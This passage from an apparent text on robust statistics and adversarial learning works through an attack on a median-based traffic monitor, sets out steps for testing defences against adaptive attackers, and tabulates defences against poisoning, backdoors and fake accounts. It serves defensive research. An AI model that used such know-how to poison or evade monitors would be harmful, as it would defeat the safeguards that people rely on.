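In the small example, an attacker who knows that the monitor uses medians could do better by adding 15 units to the route in a random half of the windows. The robust spread along the route is then about 11, more than the main direction's 10, so the robust method picks the route. This attack adds an average of 7.5 units per window, compared with 6 before. It would not work against ordinary PCA, because the variance along the route would be only about 60. Nelson lists the worst attack on Antidote as an open problem, so a determined attacker might do more damage than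 the experiments found.

A useful test therefore has to take the defence into account:

1. Give the attacker the program, its thresholds and as much of the data as he could plausibly get.
2. Change his objective to include the defence. Against Antidote, he should try to raise the median absolute deviation.
3. Try simple attacks as well, because a complicated one may fail only through poor optimisation.
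4. Increase the planted share until the defence breaks. A median has to break at one half, so an attack that fails even there is too weak to tell the defender anything.
5. Let him continue through several rounds of retraining, and measure the harm he wants to do as well as average accuracy.

A certificate can replace such tests only within its stated limit. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual certificates, which cover small changes to an image, are unlikely to cover a rotation. They also advise showing certificates only to trusted users, because an attacker could use them to learn where not to search.

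Many systems face several of the threats in the table and need more than one method.

| Threat | What the defender has to be able to assume | Method that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A few false readings of one quantity | Fewer than half are false, and honest readings lie close together | Median or trimmed mean |
| Planted records that make a model worse on average | A small, enforced ε and clean data with limited variance | Filter, or robust gradients during training |
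| Hostile machines in federated learning | Few are hostile, and honest updates resemble one another | Robust aggregation, preferably with a filter |
| Junk traffic that misleads a monitor | It affects well under half of the time windows | Robust PCA, with checks for slow changes |
| Targeted poisoning or a backdoor | A limited number of planted records | Votes among separately trained models, and provenance records |
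| Mostly false data | A known minimum share of clean data and a few verified records | List-decodable learning |
| Fake accounts | Each identity costs the attacker a significant amount | Identity checks and rate limits before any statistics |
| Web content that changes after collection | The original copy was honest | Cryptographic hashes |
| Altered inputs to a finished model | A limit on the size or kind of change | Adversarial training or randomised smoothing |
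| An attacker with known aims and few options | Known payoffs, and a fast way to compute best responses | Solving the game |
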